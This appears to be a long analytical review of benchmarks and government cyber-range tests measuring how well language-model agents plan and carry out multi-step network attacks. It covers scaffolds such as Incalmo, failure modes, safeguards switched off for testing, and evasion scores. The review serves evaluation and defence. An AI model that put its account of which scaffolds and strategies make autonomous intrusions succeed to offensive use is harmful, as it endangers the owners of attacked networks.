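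By this standard, all 250 of AURORA's chains reached a second machine, and 59.2% did damage such as deleting files or stopping services. These results are a little hard to reconcile with the other test, in which 60.72% of steps ran. A chain can reach an objective despite some failed steps, particularly if the system replans or a person helps, but nobody has published a test that applies both measures to the same chains.

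Wang and colleagues also checked whether steps were connected, for instance whether the attack sent out the same files it had collected. In AURORA's chains, 99.4% of steps used or affected something that another step also involved, compared with 54.6% in Caldera's ready-made plans. There is no comparable figure for the model-written plans.

Missing defences also matter. Choi and colleagues switched off antivirus software but argue that their network was adequately secured, because its machines passed 91% of a government checklist. The failed items included firewalls, antivirus software and the latest security updates, which are among the most likely to stop an attack. Varunsegar, who left antivirus software running, found that a technique for hiding code inside another program failed in all 13 tests, 11 of them because security software blocked it.

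Emulation teams often turn such defences off, which is reasonable when they mainly want to see what their monitoring records. But an 84% success rate with defences off doesn't measure how well the same plan would work on a defended network.

### Why matching labels can overstate fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an emulated attack matches the threat report it reproduces. Precision and recall measure it as the overlap between two lists of techniques, so reversing the order of a plan's steps or using each technique on the wrong machine would not change the plan's score.

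The labels may also be wrong, since the model writes them for its own steps. Choi and colleagues found that 94.91% of the steps written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had valid labels, but a label counts as valid if its technique number exists in ATT&CK, whether or not it matches the step. Because the Korean reports name their techniques, a model could copy a correct label and attach it to a step that does something else. Repairs can also make a label wrong, because the model rewrites the command while the label stays the same. F1 doesn't change even if the repaired step uses a different method.

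*Graph-Based Structural Evaluation of LLM-Translated Adversary Emulation Procedures* (Elmisery, 2026) shows how far labels and substance can diverge. A language model had translated a 29-step plan from Windows to Linux. The plan emulated the ransomware group BlackCat. Elmisery represented both versions as graphs and calculated the smallest number of changes needed to turn one into the other.

The count was zero for techniques and tactics, a perfect match, and three for the traces that defenders could observe, a similarity of 0.897, which equals 1 − 3/29. But the translated plan scored only 0.43 for technical realism, where Elmisery required 0.990. One risk with such translations is that the model renames the tools but keeps the old system's logic. Some steps were also mislabeled, such as one in which the attacker logged in from outside, which had the label for sending out unencrypted data.

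This result comes from one plan and one author, and Elmisery chose the very demanding threshold of 0.990. Missing that threshold matters less than the contrast between the perfect score for labels and the poor score for realism.

Varunsegar's four-step chain got full marks for fidelity because it had the same techniques as a reference chain, in the same order. Varunsegar warns that the match proves little, because the four techniques and the reference followed the same storyline from the start. The chain also got this score even though its third step, reading passwords from a computer's memory, had failed in all 11 tests on the study's machine. The planner could include that step only because of a placeholder condition.

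### The case for conditions written by people

Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues doubt that language models can handle such conditions reliably, and their own program, Bounty Hunter, does not use one. In this December 2025 add-on for Caldera, people define what each action needs and what information it produces, and the program chooses the next action as the attack unfolds.

The program chooses each action by working backwards from the goal. By default, the goal action has a reward of 1,000 and every other action has a reward of 1, and the program multiplies a reward by 0.4 for each step it lies in the future. An action one step before the goal therefore has a value of 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401, and an action two steps before it has a value of 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.16 × 1,000, or about 161. The program runs the action with the highest value whose conditions hold, records any new information and chooses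 again. If an action fails, it tries another.

In the main test, Bounty Hunter had a library of more than 1,700 actions, and its only information about the network was a range of addresses. It took control of a three-machine Windows network in about 12.5 minutes, and when one attempt to find a password failed, it found another way. In one respect, this test was harder than those of AURORA and the model-written plans, because both start with a description of the network. But the developers had added the actions this attack needed, deliberately weakened the network's settings and switched off antivirus software. The program also relied on short sequences written by people to make the first break-in. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues rightly call the result a proof of concept.

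Another of their experiments supports the earlier doubts about chain length. They let the program choose actions partly at random and ran the same scenario 1,000 times at each of two goal values. The chains averaged 15.58 actions when the goal was worth 1,000 and 5.16 when it was worth 10,000. The shortest chains in both sets had four actions, which means that much of the extra length came from actions unrelated to the goal.

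Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues did not test Bounty Hunter against a language model. Later evidence supports their criticism of unguided models from 2025, but the criticism is too broad for language models in general. Claude seldom repaired a missing prerequisite unless the cause was a simple formatting mistake. But more than half of its failures were badly written commands, which are weak evidence of whether it understood the conditions. Guidance also makes a large difference, as the 2026 checks of AURORA's labels showed.

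### What a US laboratory reports about its Claude-based system

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory gives a more optimistic account in *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). It describes ALOHA, a system that combines Claude with Caldera. A person describes an attack in plain English, and ALOHA rebuilds and runs it. In a test on a simulated water treatment plant, the work for an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, which the laboratory says would normally take weeks.

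Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* adds that the test took place in summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model than the one in the Korean study. The researchers had also built some of the attack tools into the scaffold in advance. The time saving is the laboratory's own estimate.

Writing emulation plans with language models plausibly saves a lot of time and money. Choi and colleagues needed an average of 3.3 minutes and $0.35 of model use to write and repair a plan, although people still had to prepare the network and describe it. Their comparison with human work is weak because it relies on MITRE having published only 14 hand-written scenarios in six years, which does not show how long each one took to write.

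Neither Pacific Northwest National Laboratory nor Anthropic gives a success rate or a measure of fidelity for ALOHA, and the best evidence of its abilities is anecdotal. In one run, a ready-made tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to a different known technique that worked. In SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, project leader Loc Truong describes a run in which the system reached its objective by a route outside the original plan. Changing the route is a more flexible kind of revision than rewriting a failed command, and it would be worrying if attackers could use it.

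This flexibility is a drawback for emulation, because defenders who want to know whether they would notice a particular group's method can't find out by testing a different one. Kristopher Willis, another of the developers, described to SIGNAL Media a ransomware group's leaked manual that took 20 to 30 days to rebuild by hand and would take ALOHA about an hour. The manual contained wrong commands, and Willis noted that such mistakes can help defenders recognise the group. A system that corrects them makes the attack work better but resemble the real group less.

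## Results on open test networks, with and without a specialised system

The models that wrote emulation plans from threat reports had a description of the network and an account of what the real attackers did. On most test networks, a model gets only an address, a goal and some tools, and has to discover the rest.

In 2025, general models nearly always failed on open test networks unless a specialised system carried out the steps for them. Models from 2026 get much further with ordinary tools. It is less clear whether they plan better or mainly make fewer mistakes when carrying out plans. Nobody appears to have repeated the main 2025 comparison with current models.

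### Forty networks and three measures of success

That comparison comes from *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. The researchers tested the specialised system of the same name on MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. A program generated 30 of them. The researchers designed the other 10 by hand, basing some on common layouts and others on real incidents, such as the 2017 theft of personal data from the US credit agency Equifax. Each network has between 2 and 48 critical assets, which are either files to steal or machines to take full control of.

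Incalmo and most of the systems compared with it had five runs per network, each lasting up to 75 minutes. The researchers used three measures:

- Success is whether the system obtained at least one critical asset in at least one run.
- Reliability is the number of runs, out of five, in which it obtained at least one.
- Total acquisition is the share of the network's critical assets that it obtained at least once across all five runs.

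Suppose a network has ten critical databases and a system attacks it five times. The system copies databases 1 and 2 in the first run, copies database 2 again in the second, and gets nothing in the other three. It counts as successful, with a reliability of 2 and a total acquisition of 20%. The success measure is generous, but it makes sense for a defender because the theft of even one database is a serious problem.

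Singer and colleagues first tried several existing systems on the ten hand-designed networks. The best one gave the model a command line and instructions written with a security specialist at a leading model developer. With Claude Sonnet 4, it got some of the data in two networks. The researchers then ran this system, as a baseline, and Incalmo on all 40 networks, both with Sonnet 4.

| Result, out of 40 networks | Incalmo | Best baseline |
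|---|---|---|
| At least one critical asset in any run | 37 | 3 |
| At least one critical asset in all five runs | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the critical assets | 21 | 0 |
| All critical assets | 9 | 0 |

The baseline never obtained more than 24% of the critical assets in any network. Incalmo obtained more than the baseline in 37 networks and the same share in the other three. Its successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use.

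### The model chooses and the software acts

With the baseline, the model writes every command itself. With Incalmo, it chooses among five tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information, and sending data out. Purpose-built programs that don't use a language model then carry out the task. Incalmo also records the machines and passwords found so far, so the model can look them up instead of keeping them all in its context.

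In one run on the Equifax network, the model took over a web server that gave no further access, so it tried another. It had the software search that server and used the passwords it found to reach the databases. The model still had to choose the route, and it could pick a new one when the first failed, which the repair system in the Korean study did not allow.

Incalmo also does some of the planning. When the model issues a command to move to a certain machine, the software looks for a route and picks a known weakness to use. For a command to send data out, it finds a path through the network. The gap between 37 networks and 3 therefore reflects the value of this planning as well as reliable execution.

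### What the models did without Incalmo

To find out why the baselines failed, Singer and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each network and compared it with the logs. Their most detailed analysis covered only the two networks where the best baseline had done best. Depending on the model and network, 47–90% of the baseline's commands were irrelevant to the goal, and it implemented 6–41% of its tasks wrongly. The paper describes the second range once as a share of the relevant tasks and once as a share of all tasks, so the range is only a rough measure of how common such mistakes were.

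The first range probably overstates how badly the models chose tasks, because even a sensible attacker in an unfamiliar network tries some things that don't help. Incalmo, for example, took a detour through a useless web server, which would look wasteful to anyone who already knew the route. The researchers counted a task as irrelevant if its tool and the machine it ran on did not appear in the reference solution, and then checked by hand for alternative solutions.

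Even so, some choices were plainly poor. PentestGPT, an older specialised system that recommends steps for a person to carry out, often suggested covering tracks on the attacker's own computer. It stopped after six commands at most. The researchers ran it only with GPT-4o, the model its developers recommended, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would perform with a newer model.

The best baseline also struggled to maintain the access it had gained. It often relied on repeating a break-in to run more commands on a machine, an approach that becomes fragile as the attack chain grows. Its context also filled up, and in one case a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file locations.

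Caldera, MITRE's emulation platform, uses no language model and has more than 1,000 ready-made actions, but it also did poorly. It frequently attacked the machine it was running from. This suggests that having many working actions is not enough if the software chooses badly among them. But Caldera's library may also have lacked some of the actions these networks required. Bounty Hunter, the Caldera add-on that plans backwards from a goal, could not complete its developers' own test until they added actions.

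### How much of the failure was bad planning

The models probably knew enough about attack techniques. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) tried out three benchmarks under *OCCULT*, MITRE's framework for measuring how much language models could help with real attacks. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test about attackers' methods. Singer and colleagues later published the results on 40 networks and found that DeepSeek models could not even run commands properly on those networks, although they don't say which version they tried.

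OCCULT was designed to avoid all-or-nothing tests, and it also had models act as attackers in a simulation called CyberLayer. Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral models did markedly better there than earlier models. In another OCCULT case study, a language model attacked a private multi-machine network. Singer and colleagues describe this case study as similar to a cut-down version of Incalmo that they tested.

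This was one of several versions they made by removing or replacing parts of the system.

| Version of Incalmo | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete system, with ten different models | Success in 6 to 9 of 10 networks, depending on the model |
| Model cannot consult the record of the network or the software's suggested routes | Success in 1 to 5 fewer networks |
| 19 small ready-made actions replace the five large tasks | No success in 10 networks with any of the ten models |
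| A language model carries out all five tasks | No success in 3 networks |

The third version is the most informative about planning. It gave the models ready-made small actions, such as reading a file or using a particular known weakness, so they had much less room to write a bad command. They could also still consult the record of the network, yet they failed everywhere. This suggests that choosing and ordering many small steps was a serious problem by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the paper reported how these runs failed, because a model can also fail by choosing the right action but giving it the wrong target.

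The size of the steps could matter so much because larger steps leave a model fewer choices to get wrong. If a model makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, it gets five in a row right 59% of the time, but 30 in a row only 4% of the time. Real attacks are more forgiving than this calculation, because a model can notice a mistake and try again.

The last version shows that execution was also a problem. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 both planned the attack and carried out all five tasks, the system failed on all three networks. When the model carried out only the task of moving between machines and the ordinary software did the other four, the system succeeded on all three. The model was limited to ten interactions per task, so a higher limit might have helped.

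Small models also did well with the complete system. Claude Haiku 3.5 copied all the databases in the Equifax network, where the larger Sonnet 4 had copied only one with the baseline. Haiku was less efficient, and on another network it wasted 35 minutes by taking over the same 15 servers twice. Singer and colleagues conclude that the design of the tasks matters more than the size of the model. That is right for these networks, but if a small model can write the plan, the software must have made planning fairly easy, so the 37 successes aren't evidence of strong planning.

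Most of the remaining failures were planning mistakes. In the three networks where Incalmo obtained no assets, an attacker had to scan from outside and then again from a captured machine inside. The models didn't seem to account for the second scan revealing parts of the network that weren't visible from outside. In other networks, the model took one asset and stopped, even though the software could have shown it further routes.

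### Limits of the 2025 comparison

All the weaknesses in MHBench were already public, and nobody defended the networks, so the comparison shows whether a system can link known weaknesses together without opposition. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks when the researchers tried to test its reasoning models and GPT-5, so the results leave out some of the strongest models of the time.

Incalmo may also have suited these networks unusually well. Anthropic's *cyber toolkits* page describes an earlier version of the study with only the ten hand-designed networks, where models using Incalmo fully compromised five and partly compromised four. According to the page, the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and real networks would need new ones. The 30 generated networks partly address this concern, because nobody could tailor the software to their layouts in advance.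 But they contain only known types of weakness, and a system with a suitable tool for each has a large advantage over a model that must write its own.

This makes 3 out of 40 a poor estimate of what a general model could do with good tools, and 37 out of 40 a poor estimate of what it could plan alone. The result is still fair as a test of a product, because a defender who wants a working exercise has no reason to care whether the model or the software produced it.

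### Newer models with ordinary tools

In January 2026, Anthropic published a rare comparison of an earlier and a later model on the Equifax network. With standard tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped while it was still looking for machines, but it succeeded with Incalmo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole all the simulated personal data with the same standard tools. It identified the weakness immediately and wrote its own code to exploit it.

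On the network based on the Equifax breach, a newer model could do what Incalmo's software had done for earlier models. But that breach is one of the best-documented in history, and the model's training data surely included many accounts of it. A network with the same structure but less famous weaknesses would test planning better.

In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight company-like networks at Fudan University, with 156 internal machines in total. Of these, 43 belong to the intended attack chains and the other 113 are decoys, so a model has to work out which machines are worth attacking. Some networks also have antivirus software, traps that reveal an intruder, or a simulated defender. The benchmark also includes separate tests on single web applications.

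Six pairings of a model and a scaffold had three runs each, with up to 500 steps and two hours per task. GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, did best, reaching 31.7% of its targets on average when given only an entry point. Counting a target as solved if any of the three runs reached it raises that figure to 43.9%. The other five pairings averaged between 5.7% and 15.0%.

These percentages count individual targets, so they are closer to MHBench's total acquisition than to its success measure, which counts a whole network as a success if the attacker obtains at least one asset in five tries. The gap between 31.7% and Incalmo's 37 out of 40 therefore doesn't show that 2026 models do worse than 2025 models with a specialised system.

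GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also ran in different scaffolds (Codex and Claude Code, respectively), so part of the gap between them could come from the scaffolds rather than the models. Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs that Opus refused to continue.

The largest of these tests is RangeBench, introduced in *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,148 generated networks, each with a chain of three break-ins that a model has to complete in order. Four models each attempted every network once at each of three levels of information. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the whole chain in 15.4% of runs when given only an entry address and a goal. A map of the network raised this to 20.1%. When it was also given the weaknesses to use and any passwords it needed, it succeeded in 55.7% of runs.

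Finding the way in was therefore a much larger obstacle than not knowing the layout. The other three models showed the same pattern at lower levels. But the hints may also have helped by naming public weaknesses, which lets a model recall what it has read about them.

Even with all the hints, many attacks stopped partway. Jiang and colleagues stress that among runs that completed the first break-in, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed later, depending on the model. The details suggest that models don't lose track as an attack goes on. Kimi K3 completed the first break-in in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. Of the runs that reached the second break-in, 87% completed it (64.2/73.8), and of those that reached the third, 87% completed it (55.7/64.2).

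The later break-ins went better than the first, as they did on average for the other models. This may be partly because runs that got past the first break-in tended to be on easier networks. The success rate should still fall along a chain of uncertain steps, so a fall isn't by itself evidence of bad planning.

When the network grew from about 7 visible machines to about 50, Kimi K3's success rate fell only moderately, from 60.8% to 50.2%, but its typical number of tool calls rose by 70%. These runs included all the hints, however, which identified the machines that mattered.

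Getting onto one machine is also weak evidence of what a model can do across several. In *CyberPersistBench* (2026), two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each installed something on at least one target machine in 67.7% of tasks, but they differed considerably in how often they secured lasting access across all the machines a task required.

None of these results is an upper limit on what language models can do. GPT-5.5 has already had several successors, and newer OpenAI models have beaten Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

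### Where attacks by newer models break down

According to some recent reports, models usually choose the right approach but carry it out incorrectly. Underhill (2026), in *BSides 2026*, describes research by Tarun Koyalwar, who studied every step that models took against 54 web applications. In failed runs, the models had often named the right weakness, then sent a badly formed request or attacked the wrong machine. Of the 54 applications, 52 were solved by at least one open model and 48 by at least one closed model.

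These were single applications, where an attack may take only a few steps. Planning matters more in longer attacks. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted 200 failed runs from five specialised systems into two groups. In 42% of the runs, the system had a sound approach but lacked a tool, used one wrongly or misread its output. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but failed in other ways, such as forgetting a password it had found or pursuing one route for too long.

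The share of failures that better tools would fix depended on the length of the attack. On web tasks of one to three steps, better tools would have fixed 68% of the failures. On a network of five Windows machines, where attacks took five to ten steps, 79% of the failures were a kind that better tools don't fix. Koyalwar's finding fits the short tasks well, but there is no reason to extend it to whole networks.

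The failures in AgentCyberRange look more like those on the longer attacks. Liu and colleagues report that models spent many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. In one typical failure, a model took over a company's internal wiki but never searched it properly for passwords, one of which would have opened the next system. The models seemed to treat the wiki as a finished target, while an experienced tester would use it as a source of information.

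The same analysis has an example of luck in execution. GPT-5.5 attacked one service with a ready-made tool and failed, but in another run on the same network it wrote its own code and got in. Whether an evaluator concluded that the model had the ability would have depended on which run they saw, and neither conclusion would have had much to do with the model's plan.

The Canadian study *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the abilities more directly by changing who writes the plan. It tested models on two attack scenarios on a Windows network, under three conditions. In the first, a human expert had divided the attack into nine or ten ordered steps, with a check for each. In the second, the model divided the attack into steps itself. In the third, the model had only the goal and whatever it could observe from its starting point. Five other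 language models then read the logs and voted on the main reason progress stopped.

| Who planned the attack | Main problem, first scenario | Main problem, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Mostly execution | Planning or recovery |
| Model, before starting | Planning | Mostly execution |
| Model, while exploring | Mixed | Planning |

In the first scenario, models given a human plan mostly made mistakes in the wording of commands. Without a plan, they relied on assumptions they had not checked, for example that a password for one account would also work for another. The second scenario nearly reversed this pattern. Even with an expert's list of ten steps, the models made unfounded assumptions within individual steps, and none of them reached the last three.

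The models rarely recovered well from failures in the second scenario. They often switched tools or rewrote a command but kept the assumption that had caused the failure. In both conditions where the steps were laid out beforehand, every vote was that the model had not adapted meaningfully. Claude Opus 4.5 did adapt in the first scenario, where it gave up on one way of getting passwords, switched to a different method and reached the goal.

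This is a small study, and the votes are weak evidence. Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed only the best run for each combination of model and condition, and at least four of the five voters agreed in just 12 of the 23 main cases. The models also date from late 2025. But the design is good, and the disagreement among voters is informative. When a model assumes that a password will work and keeps sending commands that depend on it, "planning", "execution" and "recovery" are all fair descriptions of what went wrong.

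### Whether specialised systems still have an advantage

Deng and colleagues argue that much of the value of older specialised systems came from compensating for weaknesses in older models, such as limited memory and poor knowledge of tools. As evidence, they report that the gap between the best and worst of five systems shrank by about half when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

The gap between systems narrowed less clearly with GPT-5 than the researchers claim. On the 104 web tasks, the systems scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The gap fell from 12 percentage points to 9, and it halved only as a proportion of the lowest score. On 13 single machines, the researchers say the gap fell from two machines to one, but this leaves out Cochise, a system specialised in Windows networks, which stayed at four machines while the others rose to seven or eight. On the five-machine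 network, the gap was one machine with either model.

These figures also compare specialised systems with one another, so they can't show how much any one system adds to a general model with ordinary tools.

The same researchers built a new system, PentestGPT v2, which estimates how hard each route will be and drops those that seem hopeless. With the best models, it compromised four of the five Windows machines, while older systems using the same models compromised two at most. The improvement is large, but it was measured on one small network. On the web tasks, PentestGPT v2 solved up to 91%, compared with 61% for the best older system. So at the start of 2026, the software around a model could still greatly affect how well it performed.

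Liu and colleagues later tried PentestGPT v2 on AgentCyberRange. Like the general models, it failed because it didn't search captured machines for information that would help it get further. They conclude that a specialised design does little to overcome the main difficulties. But they tried it only on cases that every general model had already failed, so their test couldn't reveal an advantage on easier ones.

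Models can also be specialised by training them for security, but this has shown no clear advantage so far. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a security model called alias1 solved 50% of a set of network exercises, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The predecessor of alias1 solved 30%.

CyberScoop's *Forget the model* reports a July 2026 test in which Cato Networks, a security company, combined GPT-5.5 and a security version of it with the company's own software. Starting with a stolen low-level account and no map of the network, the combination completed whole attacks in six scenarios, sometimes in as little as 40 minutes. Security companies tend to say that the scaffold matters more than the model, and a Cato researcher said the software really helped the model's reasoning. That may be true, but the article gives no results for the same models without the software, and Cato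 has an interest in the answer because it sells security products.

Newer models probably need less help with the mechanics of an attack. On the Equifax network, Sonnet 4.5 could do alone what Sonnet 3.5 could do only with Incalmo. Help with keeping track of information and abandoning bad routes seems to have stayed useful for longer, judging by PentestGPT v2, although the models in that test are now about a year old.

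A direct answer would not cost much. MHBench is public, and running a current model five times on each of its 40 networks, with and without Incalmo, would take 400 runs. Singer and colleagues report that a run cost at most $15 in 2025. At that price, the 400 runs would cost $6,000, provided the model's safeguards don't block them.

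## Results on government cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before and after release. It ran three OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range with their cyber safeguards switched off, so refusals should not have cut any attempts short.

In April 2026, the best model took over a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 runs. By December, two newer models had taken over a hardened network in every run that finished. These results are strong evidence that the best general models can plan and carry out an attack without human help. They are much weaker evidence of how the models would perform against a company with a working security team, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models a head start.

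### What the three ranges test

AISI earlier relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. But each challenge tests specific skills in isolation, so AISI also built ranges where an attack takes many steps across several machines.

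| Range | What it simulates | Length of attack | Planted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | 32 steps | Yes |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | 7 steps | Yes |
| Zero Energy | Hardened network of a research company | No set number of steps | No |

The Last Ones covers an attack from initial reconnaissance of the network to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery, although part of the attack route runs through ordinary office systems.

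In both ranges, AISI describes an attacker who already has a way into the network. Neither network has defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. The designers also left a vulnerable route through each network, so a run tests whether the model can find that route and follow it to the end.

### Why the April and May figures differ

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs, but it could not complete Cooling Tower. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Both sets of figures are right, because AISI's May test used a newer version of the model that Anthropic had produced under the same name.

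Ten runs are too few to show that the newer version is twice as good at The Last Ones. The change on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, since the earlier version had never completed it.

GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs in the May results. An earlier report by gentic.news gave 2 of 10. The reason for the change is unclear, but a difference of one run matters little. The gentic.news report also cites a warning from AISI that these abilities are emerging from general improvements in AI, which would explain why two companies' general models reached this point within weeks of each other.

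Because The Last Ones has a known route, AISI can also measure how far a failed run got. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. It completed all 32 in three of its ten runs, which implies that the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32.

These averages are weak evidence that a few steps are much harder than the rest. If every step were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would have about a 95% chance of completing each one, and would finish the whole range in about one run in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, which would still happen about 9% of the time if the steps were equally hard. The RangeBench results fit the same pattern, since models that completed the first break-in usually completed the later ones too. In both tests, models seem to get stuck at particular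 obstacles more than they lose track of a long attack.

The April failure on Cooling Tower was of this kind. AISI notes that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

Cooling Tower is harder than The Last Ones, even though it has 7 steps and The Last Ones has 32. If the steps within each range were equally hard, the newer Mythos Preview would have had about a 98% chance of completing each step of The Last Ones, but only about 84% for each step of Cooling Tower. A step in Cooling Tower therefore probably takes much more work, so the number of steps is a poor basis for comparing the ranges, as it is for AURORA's chains.

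### A range with no planted route

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It then built a series of harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the hardest one so far.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection software on individual machines.

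The models started on a computer with standard security-testing software and a connection to the network. They had no login details for the network and no internet access. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, and they received no other guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
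| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated fault in the test equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different instructions. Its failures under these test conditions may not show the limit of its ability.

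GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run beat the range in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, but its median run took nearly three times as long. Some news coverage compared the fastest time with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this is unfair, because building a secure network is a different job from breaking into one. A better comparison would be with human attackers on the same range.

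The five months matter to anyone who designs these tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", but the first models to succeed did so the first time AISI used it. When two strong models solve a range in every run, testers can use it to compare them only by time and cost.

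### What a planted route gives away

When designers build an attack route into a range, they guarantee that a workable plan exists. In the example of the locked study, somebody has put the key in the kitchen. The person may have to search several rooms to find it, but the key and the lock are both ordinary. A model on such a range can make a lot of progress by trying familiar weaknesses until one works.

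In the planning notation (P, A, I, G), a designer plants a route by making sure that some sequence of known actions in A leads from the starting state I to the goal G. Zero Energy's designers instead tried to remove such sequences, so a model had to find actions that were not on their list and work out what each one required and what it would change.

AURORA's language model can work these out from documentation, but a model on Zero Energy has to learn by experimenting. According to the technical report that Zorz quotes, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

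The best evidence of planning is that the models combined what they learned, which means that later steps built on earlier results. The length of the runs is also evidence of planning. A model that kept a single attack going for 15 or 40 hours, and succeeded every time, must have been fairly good at remembering what it had found and at abandoning approaches that didn't work. Deng and colleagues found that difficulties with these two tasks were among the main weaknesses of the specialised systems they tested.

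The result is also hard to explain by memorization, unlike Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on the Equifax network. Zero Energy was new, the company in it was fictional, and its designers knew of no solution, so the training data is very unlikely to have contained one.

Without a planted route, though, the test mixes planning with discovery. A model could be excellent at ordering steps and still fail because it never found a weakness to build on, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is poor evidence that it plans badly. There is also no official list of steps, so a failed run can't be scored as, for example, 16 steps out of 32. And a success could in principle depend on one brilliant discovery followed by a few simple steps, which would require little planning.

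Tests of separate skills give some idea of where GPT-5.6 Sol fell short. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found only small differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on many short tasks. On tasks that simulate network attacks, Sol averaged 94% and Astra 100%. On finding and exploiting weaknesses, Sol scored 85% and Astra 100%.

Sol had no successes. The larger gap in finding and exploiting weaknesses is a more likely reason than small differences adding up over a long attack, because that ability matters most on a range without a planted route, and small differences would probably still have allowed an occasional success. Sol may also have needed more time.

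### How much the caveats matter

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, stresses that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. Switching the safeguards off is the right choice for a test of ability, because otherwise AISI would have measured a mixture of the models' ability and their tendency to refuse. Refusals had already left gaps in the Incalmo and AgentCyberRange results.

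The choice means that the results don't describe the public product. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help, and Thesis9 reports that only a smaller group of approved security users can get a more permissive version. Zero Energy wasn't built to test how well those safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

This distinction also weakens an argument that Epoch AI, a research group, attributes to sceptics about Mythos Preview. The sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. But most people who used GPT-5.5 had a version with safeguards, so the model could be very capable without its launch causing a catastrophe.

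The setup error is more serious because it let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they in effect started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The 23 successes are therefore still good evidence of what the models could do once inside this network, but they are not evidence that the models could break into it from outside.

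The error distorts the comparison with The Last Ones less, because that range also starts after the attacker has got in. It arguably makes Zero Energy more realistic, since real networks contain unintended mistakes, but it also makes the network less hardened than its designers thought. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which should show how much the head start helped.

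The lack of defenders who respond to attacks limits the conclusions most. AISI had said in April that it wanted ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automatic protection software, but no human or AI security team watches for alarms and acts on them.

The results on Zero Energy give no reason to expect the models to succeed against an active security team. The median run took 15.4 hours, which is much shorter than the 11-day median for detection, but the detection figure comes from real intruders, who usually have good reason to be quiet. The models had no security team to hide from, and long series of experiments on a company's systems could easily attract attention. Irregular also found almost no improvement in evasion from GPT-5.6 Sol (51%) to GPT-6 Astra (52%), so the ability that separated these two models on Zero Energy seems to be different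 from the ability to avoid being noticed.

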